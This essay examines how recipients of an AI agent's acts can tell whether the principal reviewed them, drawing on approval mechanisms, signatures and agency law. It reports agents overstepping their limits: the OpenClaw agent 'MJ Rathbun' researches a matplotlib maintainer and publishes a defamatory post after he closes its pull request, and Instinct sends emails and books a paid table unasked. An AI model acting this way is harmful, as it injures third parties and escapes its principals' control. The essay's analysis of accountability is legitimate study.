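# How AI agents can show which of their actions a person reviewed and approved

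## What a recipient needs to know about an agent's act

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes actions for someone, such as sending an email, changing a calendar, placing an order or publishing a post. The person or organisation it acts for is the principal. Whoever receives the act or relies on it is the recipient. The act normally goes out under the principal's name and from the principal's account, so it looks the same to the recipient whether the principal did it personally or was unaware of it.

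Agents of this kind became ordinary office tools in 2026. In August Anthropic let its Claude models send email from users' Gmail accounts and promised users "You control when it needs your approval". TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reported a large number of replies, many of them from people who disliked the idea of emails going out unseen. In November Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced the general release of two tools that connect agents to Gmail, Calendar, Chat and Drive, with built-in user confirmations and audit logs.

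Suppose Ruth runs a small design studio and has such an agent. In one morning, the agent emails a former colleague to decline a dinner invitation, accepts a supplier's renewal at €4,000 for the year, and replies on a public forum to a critic who called the studio's work shoddy. All three messages go out under her name. The colleague wants to know whether Ruth gave the invitation any thought. The supplier mainly wants to know whether it can hold her to the €4,000. The critic and everyone else reading the forum want to know whether the reply expresses her opinions.

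*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the position of a supplier approached by a customer's agent. The supplier does not know whether the customer authorised the agent, how far that authority goes, or whether this is the same agent the customer set up. The customer may later disown the deal.

### Degrees of involvement

Quite different histories could lie behind the same acceptance email.

| Ruth's involvement | How the €4,000 renewal came about | Did she see the acceptance before it went out? |
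|---|---|---|
| She wrote it | Ruth typed the acceptance and the agent only sent it | Yes |
| She approved the final version | The agent showed her the exact text and terms, and she agreed | Yes |
| She approved limits in advance | Ruth had told the agent to renew existing suppliers up to €5,000 | No |
| She gave only general access | Ruth had connected the agent to her mailbox and said nothing about contracts | No |
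| She accepted it afterwards | The agent went ahead without authority; Ruth found the email that evening and told the supplier she would honour it | No |
| She never knew | The email sits unopened in her sent folder | No |

Specific approval means that the principal saw the act in its final form and agreed to it before it took effect. Advance approval means that she agreed to limits or instructions and the agent chose the act within them. An unreviewed act is any act she did not see before it took effect, including acts under advance approval. Ratification means that she accepted an unauthorised act afterwards, which makes it binding as if she had authorised it from the start.

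The rows can overlap, so they do not form a strict scale. "General access" describes what Ruth permitted and "never knew" describes what she found out, so one email can belong to both. Specific approval is also easy to lose. If Ruth approves a draft and the agent then corrects a date, she has not approved the version the supplier receives. Nor has she approved the full terms of a renewal if the prompt reads "Accept renewal, €4,000?" and leaves out the clause on notice periods.

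One product can produce several of these histories. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks for approval before it sends, answers or forwards an email or responds to a calendar invitation. In Auto mode, it can do these things without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. The help page mentions no label on the outgoing email to show the recipient which setting was on.

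*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, finds three common arrangements. The agent may pause for approval before consequential actions, it may act and then have a person inspect the result before the work continues, or it may run alone and stop only when it meets a risk signal such as an irreversible step. Operators can choose a different arrangement for each task and tool. Ruth could reasonably have her agent ask for approval before it sends contracts but not dinner invitations, so a recipient who knew which agent she used would still learn little about whether she had approved a particular message.

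Requiring a person to approve every action probably won't work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, people cannot approve each one. It recommends having people make decisions at points chosen for their risk and reversibility, using monitoring and batch review as well, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. If companies take that advice, the share of unreviewed acts will grow.

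### The user's role and the single act

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, provides the best-known vocabulary for how much a person is involved. It sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user.

At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request. The agent carries out its own suggestions only after the user approves them. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit its output or take over. A *consultant* comments on the agent's plan and direction but may be unable to edit the output directly. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or a sign-off on something consequential, and can specify beforehand which actions require sign-off. An *observer*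 has activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

Some of this matches Ruth's table. Operators and collaborators will often have written the text or approved its final version. A consultant has mostly approved a plan, which is closer to advance approval. An observer can't approve anything along the way, so she either accepts an act afterwards or never hears of it.

The "approver" role does not match specific approval, despite its name. Feng and colleagues illustrate the role with an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. Before writing its report, the agent asks the user to confirm that the report will be a casual document in bullet points. When the user says yes, they approve a description of a text that does not exist yet. Similarly, if Ruth's agent had asked "Shall I answer the critic politely?", her yes would not have shown the critic that she had approved the reply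 itself.

The levels also describe agents, but a recipient has to judge a single act. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the developers' design decision about how far an agent should run without its user. They propose that an outside body test agents and issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which each one operates. A supplier who saw a certificate capped at the approver level would learn that Ruth's agent could ask her, but not whether it had asked about the €4,000. The supplier would learn more from a cap at the operator level, because such an agent carries out its own suggestions only after the user agrees, but few people would buy one to clear their inbox.

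### Three questions that get mixed up

A recipient needs to know three things about an agent's act: whether an AI was involved, whether the agent had authority, and whether the principal reviewed the act. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others. Suppose Ruth read the email to her colleague on her phone and pressed "send". The renewal fell under her €5,000 rule, and she did not see it. She had given the agent her forum login so that it could summarise threads for her, and had never mentioned posting.

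| Act | AI involved? | Agent authorised? | Ruth reviewed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining the invitation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepting the renewal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answering the critic | Yes | No | No |

The label "written with AI" would be true of all three and would settle nothing that the recipients care about. Other combinations exist. A human assistant with Ruth's password could send an email that she never sees, with no AI anywhere. Or Ruth could be an employee whose company caps her signing power at €3,000, in which case she could read every line of the renewal and approve it and still lack the authority to accept it. (Authority here means actual authority, the power that the agent reasonably understands the principal to have given. The law may also bind a principal through apparent authority, when her own conduct led the recipient reasonably to believe in a power she never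 gave.)

Recipients often don't even know whether AI was involved in an act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that a person who gets an agent's email or reads its post may not know that an AI system is involved. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that most do not disclose by default that they are AI, either to their users or to third parties. The index relied on public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025, and did not test how the agents behave.

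There are worked-out proposals for showing an agent's authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a third party to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the necessary permissions. The agent would carry a delegation token, a digital credential signed by Ruth that specifies the agent, its scope and an expiry date. This would help the supplier a good deal, but Ruth issues the token before the agent does anything, so the supplier would see the same valid token whether she had studied the renewal or had never heard of it.

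A principal's permission and intention can differ too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, recommends that tools distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. For example, Ruth's forum login allows her agent to post, but she meant the agent only to read.

### Shown, read, understood, endorsed

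Even "Ruth reviewed it" could mean that the software showed her the text, that she read it, that she understood it (including the notice period), or that she endorsed it, meaning she wanted it to stand as her own act. Any of these can happen without the next.

Under *Web Authentication*, the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) standard for logging in to websites, user consent "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", but the device registers only a gesture. In a "test of user presence", the user typically just touches the device, and the result is a yes or a no. A stricter test asks for a PIN or a fingerprint to tell users apart, though W3C notes that several people may know the same PIN or enrol their fingerprints on one device.

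An outside record can show fairly reliably that a device displayed certain text and that someone then made a certain gesture. Whether the person read and understood the text has to be inferred. If Ruth's phone displayed an eighty-word email and someone pressed "send" two seconds later, she very likely did not read it. A gap of two minutes is weak evidence that she did, since she might have been making coffee. An edit is better evidence, because if she changed a sentence, she read at least that sentence.

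Endorsement is the hardest to establish, because approving becomes a habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference, and South and colleagues likewise note that users who face frequent prompts may grant permissions without reviewing them properly. Feng and colleagues add that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved.

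### Hashes and digital signatures

Many of the stronger ways to record an approval use two tools from cryptography. The first is a hash, a short string that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" with a capital gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who kept a file's hash can later tell whether the file has changed, even by a comma. However, anyone can compute a hash, and it doesn't identify who did.

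A digital signature links a document to a person's key. Ruth's device generates a pair of linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and shares the other (the public key). To sign the renewal, the device computes the document's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The supplier then checks the signature against the document and the public key. The check succeeds only if that private key signed that exact document, so it fails if somebody changes €4,000 to €40,000.

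*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives an example of a dispute over what a client approved. A creative agency drafts a campaign with AI, and the client approves it by email. Six months later, the client's new marketing chief insists that the tagline is not the one the client approved, and the predecessor who sent the email has left. Under the protocol, the client would have signed an approval containing the hash of the final artwork, using a key tied to a named person's login. The paper claims that this signed approval would be enough to settle the dispute.

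The signature does show which version the client approved, which is useful, but it doesn't show whether the predecessor read the tagline. It also shows only that someone or something with access to the private key used it. If Ruth's agent runs on a laptop where her key is stored unlocked, the agent can sign its own approvals, and they will pass the supplier's check every time. Requiring her fingerprint for each signature would make that much harder.

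### Four questions for any mark

A review mark is any label, field, tag or signature that shows a recipient what kind of approval an act had. Four questions help in judging a mark: what does it indicate, who makes it, who can check it, and what happens if it is false?

Suppose the agent ends its email to Ruth's colleague with the line "Ruth has read and approved this message." No record could fully establish that claim, and the agent writes it along with the rest of the email. The colleague can check it only by phoning Ruth, and if it is false, the likely result is an awkward conversation. A digital signature on the email would establish only that a particular key signed the text. Ruth's device would make the signature, and anyone with her public key could check it. The signature would be valid even if Ruth pressed the button to sign without reading the email, and what she then owed the recipient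 would depend on law, contract or custom.

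## The matplotlib blog post: trying to establish approval after the fact

In February 2026 a software developer named Scott Shambaugh tried to work out whether any person had approved a blog post that an AI agent had published about him. The post had no review mark, and nobody knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh published his evidence as he gathered it, so anyone can see how much this kind of investigation can establish.

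### From a closed submission to an attack

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He told the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts on his blog.

On 10 February an account called "MJ Rathbun" sent matplotlib a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that a maintainer can accept or close. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up an agent on their own computer and leave it to work for days. The agent proposed replacing a function that stacks arrays of numbers with a faster one. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), an entry on the agent's blog, describes its first attempt, a script that swapped all 52 uses of the function across 20 files and broke the project's automated build almost at once. The agent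 then cut the change down to three places where the swap was safe and reported a 36% speed-up on its blog.

Shambaugh closed the request and told the agent that the issue was for human contributors. He had written up the issue himself as a "good first issue", a small job the project reserves for new programmers so they can learn how to contribute.

The agent looked up Shambaugh's record of contributions, published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and left a link to it on the closed request. According to the post, Shambaugh had acted out of insecurity and prejudice and was protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as fact. A follow-up entry, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the agent's steps, with the attack under the heading "Counterattack", and prints some of the commands it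 ran. The entry mentions no instruction from a person, but this is weak evidence that none was given, because the same system wrote both the attack and the log, and a summary of work can easily leave out the message that started it.

The agent later posted an apology and went on submitting code to other projects. (The maintainers eventually decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged the change anyway.)

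Shambaugh had asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. In mid-February the operator published an anonymous statement saying they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and they rotated between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. They wrote that they had not told it to attack Shambaugh's profile and "did not review the blog post prior to it posting". Between those two denials they wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which only makes sense if a "not" is missing. The apology was conditional and began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you", as The Decoder quoted it in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

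### What the forensic evidence can show

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Did a person approve the post before it went out? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published it with minimal involvement from the operator | 75% | No |
| The operator ordered it, or saw it happening and approved | 20% | Perhaps. Ordering a post is not the same as seeing its final text |
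| A person posing as an AI wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it | 5% | Almost certainly |

These are one well-informed man's judgements, and he did not calculate them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* is more cautious. Its title says the agent "allegedly" published the post, and the entry does not identify the operator or the model.

The best-known evidence is the pattern of the account's activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share their code. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's public actions. Shambaugh found a continuous 59-hour block from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The attack was published eight hours in. A person couldn't have worked that long without a break, so software was surely doing most of the work. But the data cover only what reached GitHub. If the operator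 had privately messaged the agent in the eighth hour to suggest a post about Shambaugh, the data would look the same. Shambaugh acknowledged when he published the evidence that it left open whether the operator had directed the attack. He also plotted activity by time of day, which might have hinted at when a human was awake. But he thought the plot reflected the habits of American GitHub users more than the agent's, since the agent was mostly reacting to other people.

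The agent researched Shambaugh and produced two long posts back to back, with factual errors, faster than a person could have done by hand. The style also suggests that an AI wrote them. The posts are full of em-dashes, bold type, lists and short leading questions, and they are equally dramatic throughout, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and wanders. The agent's posts also use straight apostrophes, whereas the operator's statement has the curly ones that word processors insert, so Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it in.

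All this is good evidence that software wrote the attack and a person wrote the statement. It shows very little about who wanted the attack written, because someone who types a single sentence to a language model also gets back text with em-dashes and straight apostrophes.

The third explanation gets only 5% because a 59-hour run of machine-written text would be surprising if a person had been faking the whole thing. It gets that much partly because people do pose as AIs. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. The run is about as likely with a nudge from the operator as without one, so the forensics barely help us choose between the explanations given 75% and 20%, which is the choice that matters for approval.

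For that choice, Shambaugh had to rely on testimony and guesses about motive. The operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their role. The agent said in a GitHub comment that its operator's instruction not to waste effort arguing with maintainers came only after the incident. But in the same comment it appeared to name itself as that operator, and Shambaugh advised against relying on it much. The operator and the agent each published a copy of the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, and the copies match except that the agent's lacks the last few lines. The operator controlled the machine, so the match is not independent confirmation, and neither copy establishes what the file contained on the night of the attack.

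A person would have had little reason to expect the post to go viral, and a troll would probably not have had the agent apologise and then leave everyone else alone. But somebody launched a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN within an hour or two of the story taking off, so a person could have hoped to profit, though Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders more likely launched it. He lists the operator's silence as evidence for both explanations. To him, the attack staying up after the apology suggests that nobody was minding the agent, but the operator's six-day wait to come forward suggests that the post was not an accident they regretted. Since the silence fits both explanations, I count it as almost no evidence.

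The operator's messages to the agent, with their times, could have settled the matter. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a short post about the case by the security writer Bruce Schneier, argued that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. The messages would need some protection against editing, because they sat on the operator's own machine. If the software had published a hash of each day's log at the time, an outsider could later have checked that the operator had not altered the log, though not that it was complete.

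Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. This is a sensible test of who controls an account now, but it can't show what that person had read on 11 February.

### "you respond, dont ask me"

If the operator's account is true, no one reviewed the post, but the agent may still have had permission to publish it.

The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes and respond to issues on GitHub. They had also told it to set up a website and blog often about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". This was advance approval for replies to anybody, on any subject, in whatever words the agent produced.

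A blog entry about a closed pull request falls within that. It is harder to decide whether an attack on a named volunteer does, because the instructions conflict. SOUL.md includes "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it forbids being an asshole and leaking private information, and adds "Everything else is fair game". One reader could fairly see the attack as breaking the rule, and another could see it as following the earlier lines. Nobody can check a blog post against "Don't be an asshole" the way anyone can compare a €4,000 renewal with the €5,000 limit that Ruth, the studio owner in the earlier example, sets when she tells her agent to renew suppliers.

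The operator may not have set these terms. OpenClaw's default personality file includes text inviting the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added or changed. Some lines look human-written, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", and others read like AI text. Shambaugh's 75% therefore covers a range of possible histories, from the operator writing a combative file to the agent gradually making it combative through its own edits. In the last case, the operator had approved only a setup in which the agent could rewrite its own instructions.

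By telling the agent "dont ask me", the operator also removed the step at which they could have given specific approval. By their own account, the agent was bringing comments to them, and they told it to stop. "I did not review the post" may well be true, but it is a poor excuse because the operator had arranged not to be asked.

The operator also seems to have learned that something had gone wrong. After the agent linked the post on matplotlib's page, it told the operator about the negative feedback, and the operator replied "you should act more professional". From then on, the operator could have read the post and taken it down. They left the agent running for six days, and whether that could count as ratification is a question for agency law.

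### Does it matter who approved it?

Shambaugh sees "a distinction with little difference" between a person ordering the attack and the agent doing it unprompted. If a person ordered it, then one person with a hundred agents can harass thousands of people with little risk that anyone will trace it. If the agent did it unprompted, then software is attacking people who get in its way. For the target, he is mostly right, because the post was equally public and damaging in either case. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog.

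Shambaugh had no one to hold responsible, and a second incident in the same week shows why he cared more about that. The news site Ars Technica covered the story and printed quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported the retraction. Ars Technica admitted the fault, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh thought the system had worked, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect. No one needed to work out which editor had looked at which sentence. MJ Rathbun had no named owner to blame, and Shambaugh has called for rules that would let people identify agents and trace them to their owners.

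That seems right about what a victim needs first. It does not make the approval question idle, though. A reader who signed as "ag" objected under his second post that blurring the line between what users intend and what AI generates lets people pass off deliberate bad behaviour as an innocent error. If the two cases get the same response, a harasser has every reason to claim that the agent did it alone. Someone who orders an attack has done something worse than someone who carelessly left a combative agent running, and the law often draws the same line. Another reader noted that blackmail requires intent, so a person who merely told an agent to contribute code would probably not be guilty if it blackmailed someone. (That is a blog comment and not legal advice, but intent does matter for many offences.)

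The right remedy also depends on the cause. Banning the operator makes sense if they ordered the post. If "dont ask me" led to it, requiring approval before the agent publishes anything about a named person would have helped, at least if the operator read what they approved. If the agent rewrote its own personality file, the fix should be made in OpenClaw, because banning one operator would leave every other installation unchanged.

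Compensation may depend less on whether a person approved the agent's actions. According to *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026), an opinion piece in Fortune by the head of EqualAI, an AI governance organisation, California law now prevents companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. An anonymous hobbyist can still escape liability because nobody can find them.

### matplotlib's rule

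matplotlib already had a rule about review before the agent arrived. Coding agents had brought a surge of low-quality submissions, and the volunteers could not keep up with checking them. The project therefore requires a human in the loop for any new code, and as Shambaugh describes it, that person must be able to demonstrate that they understand the changes. In practice, whoever is behind a submission has to have reviewed it properly before asking a maintainer to do the same.

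A maintainer can ask the contributor a question, such as why the faster function is safe in only three places, and judge the answer. This requires more of the contributor than clicking "approve", but they can paste the question into a language model and send back its answer. The agent answered this same question competently on its own blog, explaining that the swap is safe only when the arrays have matching dimensions.

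The rule also depends on maintainers noticing that they are dealing with an agent. That was easy here because the agent's website described it as one. The developer Simon Willison also pointed out in a link blog post, *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026), that its profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a habit associated with OpenClaw. An operator who wanted to get round the rule would have left those clues out. The penalty for breaking the rule is mild, since the maintainer closes the request and the contributor loses some work. The Linux kernel project goes further and has a named person sign off each patch.

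### Complaints about personal assistants

The principals in the next two cases are known, and they are the ones complaining. Both used Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology that was in private testing in San Francisco in the summer of 2026.

The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without consulting her, though she described the email as innocuous. Another investor, Jason Yeh, wanted Instinct only to look for restaurants with a free table for dinner. It reserved a table, and cancelling the reservation left him with a $200 charge he had not agreed to. Vogel recounts both incidents, citing TechCrunch for Stanton's and Forbes for Yeh's.

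Both accounts come from the users themselves, and no public log shows what either had asked for or which permissions they had switched on. Yeh has $200 at stake, which gives him a reason to remember his request narrowly. His story is still plausible, because software could confuse "find me a table" with "book me a table". The company's description of its product is firmly established. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, calls it an "autonomous personal assistant" and warns that completing a task may include "engaging third parties on your behalf". Accepting that policy is a form of agreement, but hardly approval of a particular booking.

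The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, classes the reports as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because nobody had documented actual harm. The explanation is labelled as AI-generated. The entry dates from 24 August, two days before the Forbes report, so it probably does not account for Yeh's fee.

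To the restaurant, the booking presumably looked like any other. It had held a table for a customer who cancelled, and it couldn't have known that he had only wanted a list. Better evidence may exist here than in Shambaugh's case, because a company that runs an assistant for its users could keep a record of both the request and the action that followed. But companies may not keep usable records. Vogel reports that when EqualAI took executives through a simulated crisis at a fictional company, the audit trails had too little detail to reconstruct what an agent had done.

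## Agency law: authority before the act and acceptance after it

People acted through assistants, brokers and lawyers long before software agents existed, and courts had to decide when an assistant's promise binds an employer who never heard it. The rules they developed are called agency law. These rules apply most directly to parties like the restaurant that took Jason Yeh's booking.

In the United States, the usual reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. It is not legislation, but courts rely on it heavily. Under section 1.01, as printed in the Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Only a person can be an agent in this sense. Companies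 count as persons but software does not, so the court cases below all concern human agents.

### Authority given in advance

A human agent has actual authority if, when they act, they reasonably believe from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants them to take that action, even if the principal never sees it. Under section 2.02, authority also covers whatever the principal's words imply and any step "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook's online textbook *Agency Law* (2025) gives the example of someone hired to drive a package across the country, who may buy petrol on the principal's account. An assistant given five dollars to fetch a coffee probably has no authority to buy a $12,000 espresso machine.

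The principal's consent can be very general. As DeMott explains in *Ratification*, it need not be "particularized deal-by-deal", and even when it covers a single transaction the principal need not spell out the terms. (Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke, was the Restatement's Reporter, its lead drafter.)

Two nursing-home cases in the textbook show how far this authority extends. In the first, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided in 2009, Frank Koricic signed his mother's admission papers at a home in Omaha while she stayed in her room. He never discussed their content with her, and he claimed he had not read them himself. The court still held that he had authority to sign the papers the home required, because she knew he would deal with them and had let him sign medical forms for years. But it held that his authority did not cover an optional agreement in the papers to settle disputes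 by arbitration, which gave up her right to go to court.

A federal court in Pennsylvania enforced a similar arbitration clause in 2014. John Batz, who was blind, had told the nurse that his wife should sign for him, and he stayed in the room while she read and signed the documents. The court found that this gave her express authority, so the agreement bound him even though he could not have read it.

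Both courts looked at what the principal had delegated. For Ruth, the studio owner with the €5,000 limit, this means the €4,000 renewal falls within her instructions whether or not she opens the email. Her limit mentions only the price, so it doesn't settle whether the agent could accept an unusual clause in the renewal. If the supplier had added a waiver of the studio's right to sue, Ruth could argue, as Koricic did, that permission to renew did not include permission to give up that right.

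Advance consent has to be more specific when the agent has a conflict of interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and pays the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Under section 8.06, the principal's consent would excuse the breach only if the agent had disclosed the material facts and the consent covered that transaction or a specified type of transaction. People cannot delegate some acts at all, such as swearing to their own knowledge of a fact.

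### What the recipient could reasonably believe

Recipients rarely see the principal's instructions. Apparent authority protects them when they reasonably believe that someone has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did.

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* contrasts two cases. In one, Thomas Edison's record company hired singers for recitals that compared live voices with its recordings. The company had privately told the man who booked the singers to promise payment only out of each recital's takings. He promised ordinary fees instead, and in 1917 the courts held the company to his promise because singers had no reason to suspect a condition unheard of in their trade.

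The second case, from 2006, reached the opposite result. Albert Arillotta bought old railcars from the railway company CSX, took them apart and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, a firm that shared its office with him and had given him an email address at its domain. The court held that a company email address alone does not show authority to buy railcars, because otherwise even a night watchman who had one could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

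An agent therefore can't create authority by claiming to have it. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency*, a guide to English and Singapore law, describes a narrow exception relevant to review marks. In *Kelly v Fraser*, the head of a company's employee benefits division told an employee that the pension plan had accepted a transfer of his savings. The plan's trustees had never approved the transfer, and the division head had no power to approve it for them. But they had given him the job of announcing their approvals, so his announcement bound them.

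Suppose Ruth's agent writes "Ruth has approved this" when she has not. Ordinarily, that statement would add nothing to the agent's authority. But if she had set up the agent to tell suppliers about her decisions, *Kelly v Fraser* suggests that she might be bound by the false statement. This conclusion is tentative because courts apply the exception sparingly and the case concerned a human manager.

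Apparent authority also helps recipients who can't prove that an agent had actual authority, because it lets them rely on what they saw. DeMott suspects that in some of these cases the human agent did have it, and the principal denied it only after the deal turned out badly. The recipient often can't prove this. A supplier dealing with a software agent has the same difficulty, because the instructions are in the customer's own settings and chat history.

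For the same reason, a principal who privately withdraws an agent's authority may still have to honour the agent's later acts. Under section 3.11, apparent authority lasts until the recipient can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorised. If Ruth disconnects one agent after two years of renewals but forgets that a second still has access to her mailbox, her supplier has no reason to treat the next acceptance differently. A separate rule, estoppel, covers people who never signalled that anyone had authority but carelessly let a recipient think so. The recipient must have acted on that belief and be worse off as a result, for example because it turned away another customer.

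### Acceptance after the act

Review matters much more for ratification than for authority given in advance. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, ratification normally requires the principal to know the material facts. DeMott adds that the principal must identify what they are consenting to.

In a Colorado case, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and vanished. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other side's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court refused to treat ratification as clearly established, because the client had signed nothing stating that accepting the fund's payment would approve the settlement.

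There is an exception for principals who choose not to find out. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied it in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019). USA Funds owned student loans and left a contractor to hire debt collectors. Its audits found that collectors were calling borrowers on numbers the borrowers had not agreed to be called on, but it kept accepting the payments the collectors brought in. The judges held, two to one, that a jury could find ratification either by inferring that USA Funds actually knew of the unlawful calls or by finding that it knew enough to make a reasonable person investigate and accepted the benefits without doing so.

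The exception applies only when the principal knows they lack the facts and goes ahead anyway, so it is narrower than "should have known". It also does not fit easily with the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Ratification*, which the court's website lists as revised in March 2025. The instruction requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events", and it mentions no exception.

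A person can ratify an act without explicitly saying so. In a Restatement illustration that the Ninth Circuit retells, a car salesman with no permission to speak for his dealership defames a competitor on television. The dealer ratifies the defamation by congratulating him on the appearance. Silence can also be enough when the human agent would naturally take it for approval.

The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent whose post attacked a matplotlib maintainer, is a harder case. If a court treated the agent like an employee, telling it to "act more professional" after the negative feedback would be a mild rebuke, which is poor evidence of assent, but leaving it running for six days looks more like acceptance. Not having read the post might be a weak defense, since most people who hear that their agent's post has upset someone would read it. A court could also refuse to apply ratification at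 all, because ratification means adopting an act "done by another" and a program is not another person.

Courts limit ratification because it lets the principal wait to see how an unauthorised deal turns out, for example by adopting a purchase if prices rise and disowning it if they fall. According to DeMott, the American rule lets the recipient withdraw at any time before ratification, while English law does not. German law lets the recipient demand an answer and treats two weeks without a reply as a refusal. Most systems also stop the principal from accepting only the good parts of a contract.

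### How human agents sign, and what they promise

A human agent who claims to act for someone implicitly promises the recipient that they have the authority to do so. This is the implied warranty of authority in section 6.10 of the Restatement. It arises automatically, as Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, a post on his law blog. According to Singapore Law Watch, an agent who is wrong about their authority under English and Singapore law must pay for the recipient's loss even if they acted honestly and carefully. If apparent authority binds the principal anyway, the recipient has lost nothing and can expect only token damages. A recipient who knew the agent lacked authority cannot claim.

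Human agents also have customary ways of showing their role when they sign documents. A secretary may sign a letter "p.p.", short for the Latin *per procurationem*, next to the employer's name. Someone with a power of attorney, a document granting authority to act for another person, might sign "Jane Smith, by Daniel Moss, attorney-in-fact". The wording can determine who is liable. According to Singapore Law Watch, "on behalf of" makes clear that the signer is not taking on the contract personally, but adding only "manager" or even "agent" after the name may leave the signer liable.

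These forms tell the recipient that one person signed for another. They don't show whether the principal read the document, because a secretary would sign "p.p." whether the director had dictated the letter or never heard of it. They also can't prove the signer's authority, since the signer writes them. In the Batz case, the wife certified on the form that the nursing home could rely on her authority to sign, but the court based its finding on what her husband had told the nurse.

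British law gives "p.p." a stronger effect on cheques and bills of exchange. Under section 25 of the Bills of Exchange Act 1882, a signature by procuration puts the recipient on notice that the signer's authority is limited. It binds the principal only if the signer kept within the actual limits, so anyone who accepts the document without asking about them takes a risk. The old office note "dictated but not read" is closer to a review mark, because it means the sender composed the letter but did not check the typed version.

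### Do the rules fit software?

A program can't consent to act for anyone or owe a duty of loyalty. DeMott therefore treats an "electronic agent" as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. American statutes on electronic contracts are based on the same view.

Treating software as a tool can be harsher on principals than treating it as an employee. Employers can sometimes avoid liability when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of their own. DeMott would not excuse the user of a malfunctioning program, even if it failed in a way nobody anticipated. But she was writing around 2006, about programs that traded within coded constraints. An agent that has to decide what "renew the existing suppliers" includes is doing work much more like a human assistant's, so legal scholars have returned to agency law for ideas.

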